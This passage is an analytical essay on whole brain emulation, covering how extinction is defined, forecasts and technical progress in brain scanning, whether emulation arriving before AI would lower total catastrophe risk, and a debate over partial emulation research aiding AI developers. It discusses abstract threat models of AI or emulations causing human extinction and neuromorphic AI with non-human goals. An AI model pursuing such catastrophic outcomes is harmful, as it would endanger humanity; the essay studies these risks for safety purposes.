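In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) chose to study human extinction rather than catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it matters. They acknowledge that emulation could make the concept unclear, because it is debatable whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations continued to operate. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer matters little for most current approaches to safety, though they say it could become important later.

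This question already affects forecasts of extinction, which have to define what counts as human. A market on the prediction site Manifold about extinction before 2030 uses a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Under it, a human must be biological and either descend through live births from the humans of about 2000 or be able to have viable offspring with them. The definition explicitly excludes emulations. The Metaculus question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima 2017), stood at 1 per cent in November 2025.

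By contrast, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* counts non-biological successors as humanity if biological humans voluntarily became them. Its figure of 38 per cent concerns what experts in 2100 will think of past risk estimates, so it can't be compared with the 1 per cent on Metaculus.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the definition alone can matter. Suppose a forecaster expects one of four futures once emulations exist.

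| Future | Probability | Only biological humans count | Voluntary successors also count | All emulations count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, including emulations | 3% | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Emulations kill all biological humans | 2% | Extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| All biological humans choose to become emulations | 10% | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| Biological humans survive | 85% | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
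| **Probability of extinction** | | **15%** | **5%** | **3%** |

The forecaster's beliefs about what will happen are the same in every column, but her probability of extinction is five times as high under the strictest definition as under the loosest. The definition can also change which policies seem to work. If a ban on destructive brain scans turned the third future into the fourth, it would reduce the first figure from 15 to 5 per cent and leave the other two unchanged. Under the loosest definition, preventing the massacre in the second row would not reduce the risk of extinction. For the same reason, Hanson's estimate of at most a 30 per cent chance that emulations exterminate mankind would add nothing to the risk of extinction in a forecast that counted emulations as human.

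Counting only voluntary successors avoids treating a massacre as survival, but it requires judging what is voluntary. People who have lost their jobs and savings might agree to a scan because they can't afford food. Critch and Krueger similarly distinguish involuntary extinction from extinction that is "somehow willful", in which humanity could have prevented the outcome at every point but failed to. A population might meet that condition even though no member had a good alternative.

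Gerdes doubted that humans could go permanently extinct once emulations existed. He thought brain scanning would be much harder than assembling a human genome and making synthetic egg and sperm cells, so a society of emulations could bring humans back whenever it wished. The new people would count as human under the Metaculus definition if they could have had children with the humans of 2000. A forecast of extinction by 2100 could therefore be correct even if biological humans were alive again in 2150, though the people who had died would not be among them.

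## Whether emulation will come before AI, and what the order does to total risk, 2008 to 2026

Hanson's economy of copied workers depends on emulations arriving while firms still want human labour. If another kind of AI could already do a lawyer's job for less than an emulated lawyer costs to run, nobody would lend the emulation money for a computer. *The Age of Em* therefore assumes that AI by other routes is centuries away. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, while Hanson expected emulations within about a century.

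His sample was small and informal, and the calculation assumes that each subfield advances separately at a steady pace. But the AI systems of the 2020s came from training general-purpose networks with ever more text and computing power, which brought progress in many subfields at once.

### Forecasts of emulation since 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom used the cost of computing to estimate when emulation might arrive. Because nobody knew how detailed a model of the brain would have to be, their roadmap lists several levels of detail. For each level, it gives the number of operations per second needed and the year in which $1 million would buy that much computing power. They calculated the year twice, first from the price trend for ordinary computers and then from the faster trend for supercomputers.

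| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| The electrical state of each small part of every neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| The chemicals of metabolism in each part as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

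A budget of $1 billion would make the dates about 19 years earlier on the first trend and 11 on the second, giving 2049 or 2022 for a model of every neuron's electrical state. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if this level of detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. A tenfold error in estimating the brain's complexity would move the date by only about five years, but a mistake about which row applies could move it by many decades.

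The roadmap's more cautious trend, for ordinary computers, has held up well. It projected that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2023. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an H100 chip performs about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain models need. The chip cost roughly $30,000 when new, so $1 million bought about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The supercomputer trend overestimated performance by a factor of thousands.

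Sandberg and Bostrom did worse at predicting what would hold the field back. They expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning, and they thought researchers could already try to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, nobody has faithfully emulated even *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists have known for nearly four decades.

Most later forecasts point to the same part of the century. Eth and colleagues (2013), whom 80,000 Hours cites in support of its own forecast, asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They thought this depended most on whether engineers could make tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and on whether the people developing the technology cooperated or competed. They thought the most likely of their four scenarios was one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative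 ends. Sandberg's model gave a significant chance of arrival by 2064, if emulation is feasible. Caplan gave a much lower estimate of 1 per cent within a century.

Biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues in 2025 thought that emulation was the method of reviving preserved people most likely to be developed first. This is weak evidence of when it will arrive, because one of its main rivals was molecular nanotechnology, which would have to repair a body almost molecule by molecule. More usefully, 17 of 21 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strength, rather than of molecular details. If they are right, a brain model might preserve someone's memories without including the finest levels of detail in the roadmap's table.

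The most specific recent forecast is in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an article published with the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range for the human brain almost to the end of the century.

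The expected dates for emulation have changed little since 2008, but forecasters now expect less by then. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* takes Schons's human model to be a generic brain with fixed connections, which wouldn't reproduce any particular person and couldn't learn. The emulations in Hanson's scenario, which have a particular person's memories and can learn new jobs, would have to come later.

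### Scanning and modelling in 2026

Researchers have made the most progress in mapping the brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers have also produced several complete maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. But at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a zebrafish larva's.

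Much of this cost comes from correcting the software that traces neurons through the images. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that pace, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. AI is quickly reducing this work and may eventually eliminate it.

AI can help less with imaging. Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the same machines would need about 12,000 years. A cheaper method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the connections are visible under ordinary optical microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that it could cut the cost of scanning a human brain from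 about $100 billion to about $4 billion, but only if somebody can combine the fastest existing optics with the best existing tissue preparation.

Recording what neurons do is harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has yet captured every signal from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. They expect the problem to persist in larger brains, where researchers may be able to map all the wiring but record only a small part of the activity. Someone building a human emulation would then have to work out how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

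The largest gap in researchers' knowledge may be the rules by which a brain changes. Most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory. To discover the rules, researchers would need to watch the same connections for hours or days in an intact brain, but the microscopes with the necessary resolution destroy the tissue. Small errors in the rules could matter a great deal, since antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a tiny genetic difference can alter how somebody learns or feels. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long exposure to drugs. A firm that chose a volunteer for her good character might therefore produce an emulation with a different character.

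In March 2026 a start-up called Eon claimed to have made the first brain upload with more than one behaviour, by connecting a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that the co-founder expects minds to start moving to the cloud in five to ten years, and that the company was raising money to work on mice and eventually people. Moving a simulated body this way shows that a wiring diagram can help to produce behaviour, but not that the model retains anything the original fly had learned.

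Eon's own figures make the forecast hard to believe. Its paper *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* claims a scanning rate of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain a month, and rising. At that rate, scanning a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years and a human brain about 100,000 years. To scan a human brain within ten years, Eon would have to scan 10,000 times faster.

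Small animals are a more realistic goal. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Success would show which details matter, but a scientist interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute said there was no consensus on what counts as "good enough". The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

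### If AI comes first

AI that isn't based on brain scans attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year. By late 2026 such systems write software, help with scientific research and draft contracts, which is the work Hanson imagined for his first emulated lawyer. People still disagree about how soon AI will match humans at everything. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, so it finds almost no overlap between its AGI timeline and the forecasts for emulation. Emulation would now come first only if AI stalled for decades or governments stopped it.

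This weakens Hanson's wage argument most. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour and ran at up to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same 20,000 chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Better chips would make emulations cheaper, but they would make AI cheaper too. Investors would have no reason to make billions of emulated workers, so there would be no emulation majority to tax biological humans or take their property. Biological humans could still lose their jobs and savings to AI.

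Emulation could nevertheless follow AGI quickly, because AGI could take over most of the research. The forum post's author thinks it would take about six months if everything went well and more likely over a year, mainly because some of the work can't be hurried. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and a careful project would emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain.

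People would then make emulations because they wanted a particular person. A dying billionaire might want to go on living, and a dictator might want to rule for centuries. The change of order would therefore reduce the danger from copied lawyers more than the danger of rulers who never die. It would also do less to reduce the danger of abuse, since whoever controlled the computer could still pause, copy or torment the person inside it. However, a dictator who only wanted reliable guards might prefer machines designed to obey him.

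### Two dangers instead of one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether it would be safer for emulation to come before AI. Emulations would probably not be the final form of machine intelligence, because someone could still build a different, more capable AI. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, and the total risk might be higher than if AI had come first.

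Let A be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, E the chance that emulation causes one if emulation comes first, and L the chance that AI causes one later, given that humanity has survived emulation. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − E)(1 − L) > 1 − A,

which means that L must be below 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − E).

Suppose that AI first carries a 20 per cent risk and emulation a 10 per cent risk. (These figures are illustrative.) The limit on L is then

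1 − 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 11 per cent.

For emulation first to be the safer order, the experience of living with emulations would have to remove almost half of the danger from AI. If it removed none, the total risk would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.80, or 28 per cent, which is 8 percentage points higher than if AI came first.

How large the cut must be depends heavily on how dangerous AI would have been. In the next table, the risk from emulation stays at 10 per cent.

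| Risk if AI comes first | Later AI risk must be below | Necessary cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible | – |
| 20% | 11% | 44% |
| 50% | 44% | 11% |
| 80% | 78% | 3% |

People who agree about emulation can therefore still disagree about whether it should come first, because they estimate the risk from AI differently. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everybody should welcome emulation first even if it helps only slightly, but a person who puts the risk from AI at 5 per cent should not, because the transition to emulation alone would carry a greater risk than the one it was meant to prevent.

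The comparison assumes that emulation adds no danger if it comes second. That is reasonable if the first AI proves safe and is capable enough to manage whatever comes next, but less so if AI arrives gradually and leaves rival governments in charge. If emulation carried a 5 per cent risk after AI, the total risk with AI first would rise from 20 to 24 per cent, and emulation first would be safer whenever the risk from the AI that followed was below about 16 per cent.

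### Would emulations make later AI safer?

The most obvious hope is that emulations would have human motives. 80,000 Hours notes that it is unclear what goals many other advanced AI systems would have, if any, whereas an emulation would probably begin with those of the person it came from. Those goals might change in an environment so unlike the one in which human motives evolved, and many people are selfish or cruel to begin with. Even decent emulations would reduce the risk from a later AI only if they used their position to build it more carefully than biological humans would have, or to stop others from building it carelessly.

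A thousand careful emulated engineers running at ten times human speed could do ten thousand years' work on AI safety in one calendar year. But they could also speed up the development of dangerous AI, and their employers might pay better for that. If they sped up both equally, dangerous AI would arrive sooner, with no more thought behind its safeguards than before. Any gain in safety therefore depends on who controls the emulations and what those people want.

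People also have long experience of predicting other people, so they might notice something wrong with an emulation sooner than with an unfamiliar AI. This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2014. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and have put much more effort into testing and training such models. An emulation would be as open to inspection as any other program, but anyone who tried to make it cleverer would be altering a mind that nobody had designed, and even small chemical changes to the brain affect personality.

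The warning that emulated animals would give is a better argument for reducing the risk of emulation itself. A society that used the warning to set up good institutions might also handle AI better, but the first transition might equally leave it exhausted or divided.

However, 80,000 Hours warns that scans and brain models could help people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain. Bostrom argues that neuromorphic AI would be less safe than other kinds of AI. It might be as hard to understand as a brain while having goals that no human has ever had.

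In his 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but unsure whether anyone should speed the technology up. He thinks research to speed it up could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first.

The second condition now looks hard to meet. The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* thinks emulations could affect the outcome only if governments agreed to pause AI, and then only if the pause lasted until the emulations were ready. Suppose that building them takes T months and that the pause has a hazard h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months earlier helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those last few months. The chance of that is about

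hΔe^(−hT).

It is low if the pause is very stable, since the emulations will then be ready in time anyway, and low if the pause is very fragile, since it will collapse long before they are ready. It is highest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the author's estimate of what $100 million would achieve before AGI, the chance is at most

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

That is the best case, and it applies only in a world that has already agreed to a pause.

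### Research that stops halfway

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which appeared after Zanichelli and colleagues' report, is mainly about the worry over neuromorphic AI. Its author does not object to a finished emulation, which would be a person with a person's values. She could think faster and improve herself, and she might be able to protect humanity from other AI. The author admits that power could corrupt her and that she might damage her own values by mistake, but expects unaligned AI to be so deadly that the risk would probably be worth taking.

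The harm comes earlier, from partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of the brain's useful workings without reproducing a person. The author also uses the term for the tools and knowledge needed to make them. Examples would be an accurate model of how a single neuron behaves over a long period, or a model of a patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer, that learns as real cortex does.

The argument is that researchers will succeed with some parts of the brain long before others, because some are much harder to measure or model. If the early results aren't powerful, the project is still far from emulating a person. If they are powerful, AI companies will use them, because those companies have more money and are better at turning a useful mechanism into a product. They can copy the mechanisms for learning and leave out the ones that make people kind, which they don't need. The author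 judges that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and that a research programme is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

An illustration shows what this depends on. Suppose that a programme has a 5 per cent chance of producing a true emulation, which would lower the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points. It has a 45 per cent chance of stopping partway with results that raise the risk by 2 points, and otherwise it achieves nothing. The expected change is

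0.45 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points,

so the programme does harm on average. With a 10 per cent chance of success, it would do slightly more good than harm. Everything turns on the chance of finishing and on how much AI companies could gain from unfinished work, and the author gives no numbers for either.

According to the essay, several ways around the problem fail. A secret project that did everything itself would need many people and many years, and some of its methods would leak. Researchers who tried to copy the brain without understanding it would in practice have to test their methods on small pieces, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. A model that left out learning and included only the fast electrical signals might resemble a person for no more than a minute, and the author doubts that it would be more useful than a language model.

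Filling the gaps with machine learning would be worse. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to train models that predict what neurons do from their structure. The essay's author fears that if this training rewards whatever makes the model work, it will produce mechanisms that are effective but not human. The resulting emulation might act like a person for thirty seconds and then behave more and more strangely. Its makers would also have shown AI companies how to turn a piece of brain into a more capable machine.

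The author allows that emulation research might be worthwhile if AI companies turned out to have little use for partial results, or if a model without learning proved both easy to make and valuable. It might also make sense to hurry if somebody else had already discovered the brain's dangerous methods, since the research would then have less left to reveal. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist says he wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

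### How much would AI developers gain?

History gives the argument little support so far. The essay accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, which it attributes to neuroscience not having got very far yet. That may be true, but it means past experience can't confirm the danger. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The calculation deserves limited trust, because it is in an appendix that its author says an AI model mostly wrote. It also describes an average programme at today's low level of progress, whereas the essay is about a programme good enough to come close to its goal. The effect could still be large in that rare case, even if it is small on average.

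On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the essay objected that AI companies were improving their systems perfectly well without help from brains. If governments allowed this to continue, leaks from emulation research would hardly matter, and if they banned it, emulation would be the safest thing to fund instead. The author replied, persuasively, that anyone who expects an emulation to rescue humanity must think it will be able to do something that existing AI can't. Researchers will have put that missing ability into a computer before the emulation exists, and an AI company could find it there. Under a ban, emulation research would let forbidden AI research continue.

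The same reader thought the research would stay safe if it worked up from flies to mice and monkeys, because an emulated mouse won't take over the world however long it runs. The author agreed about the mouse but replied that somebody else could enlarge its cortex many times and train the result. The reader also doubted that copying neurons would reveal how intelligence works, since researchers can already read every number inside a language model without a theory of how it thinks. This objection works better against the idea that scans would bring understanding than against the fear of theft, because a company can use a mechanism it doesn't understand.

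Another reader thought the essay too optimistic about finished emulations. The reader argued that people with greatly enhanced minds would have enormous power over everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. If that is right, completing emulation would bring less benefit than the author assumes, and the case against starting is stronger. The objection also makes risk E in Bostrom's comparison more relevant. The essay mostly sets that risk aside because its author considers other AI so much more dangerous.

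### Mapping the wiring for its own sake

The essay tentatively makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections. Its main advocate is Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who published *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* in 2023. The case for the exception in the LessWrong discussion is that mapping could help researchers learn what makes people care about one another. On the same view, a project aimed at a complete human emulation would probably do harm.

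Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method across its surface. AI developers would want to copy this method, but they would learn little about it from a map of a whole brain that cheaper studies of small samples hadn't already shown. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the innate drives behind feelings such as loneliness and compassion. It consists of a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs. Laboratories carefully describe about ten more of these groups each year, and at that pace describing them all would take centuries. Researchers could use a map of the connections to decide which groups to study first.

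If this research worked, engineers might be able to give an AI something like human kindness without emulating anybody. In Bostrom's terms, it would reduce the risk we would face if AI came first, but would not change the order. It would probably not help AI companies much in the meantime, because they can build very capable systems without knowing how compassion works.

The argument depends on the two parts being as separate as Byrnes believes and on other people using the map only as he intends. The essay's author replied that publishing a connectome would probably make it much easier for someone to build a partial brain emulation. The author also distrusts claims that a little progress towards dangerous AI will bring a lot of safety, because people have often made such claims and been wrong. Byrnes's side answered that these claims deserve suspicion but that each still needs examining,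 and that refusing every project with even a slight risk would rule out most AI safety research.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom hope that one could be copied from a list of its parts and their local rules. One comparison in the discussion is the 1972 video game *Pong*, which even the fastest modern computer can't run in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. If Byrnes is right, anyone who wanted an affordable emulation would first have to discover how the cortex learns, the knowledge he and the essay's author least want AI companies to have.

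The timetable is also a problem for his proposal. The discussion suggests that a basic map of the human brain might be finished in 2040 or 2050, and interpreting it would take years more. The same commenter puts the chance that AGI is more than twenty years away at somewhat less than half. A map finished in 2050 would therefore probably come too late to influence the first AGI, unless governments had slowed AI down.
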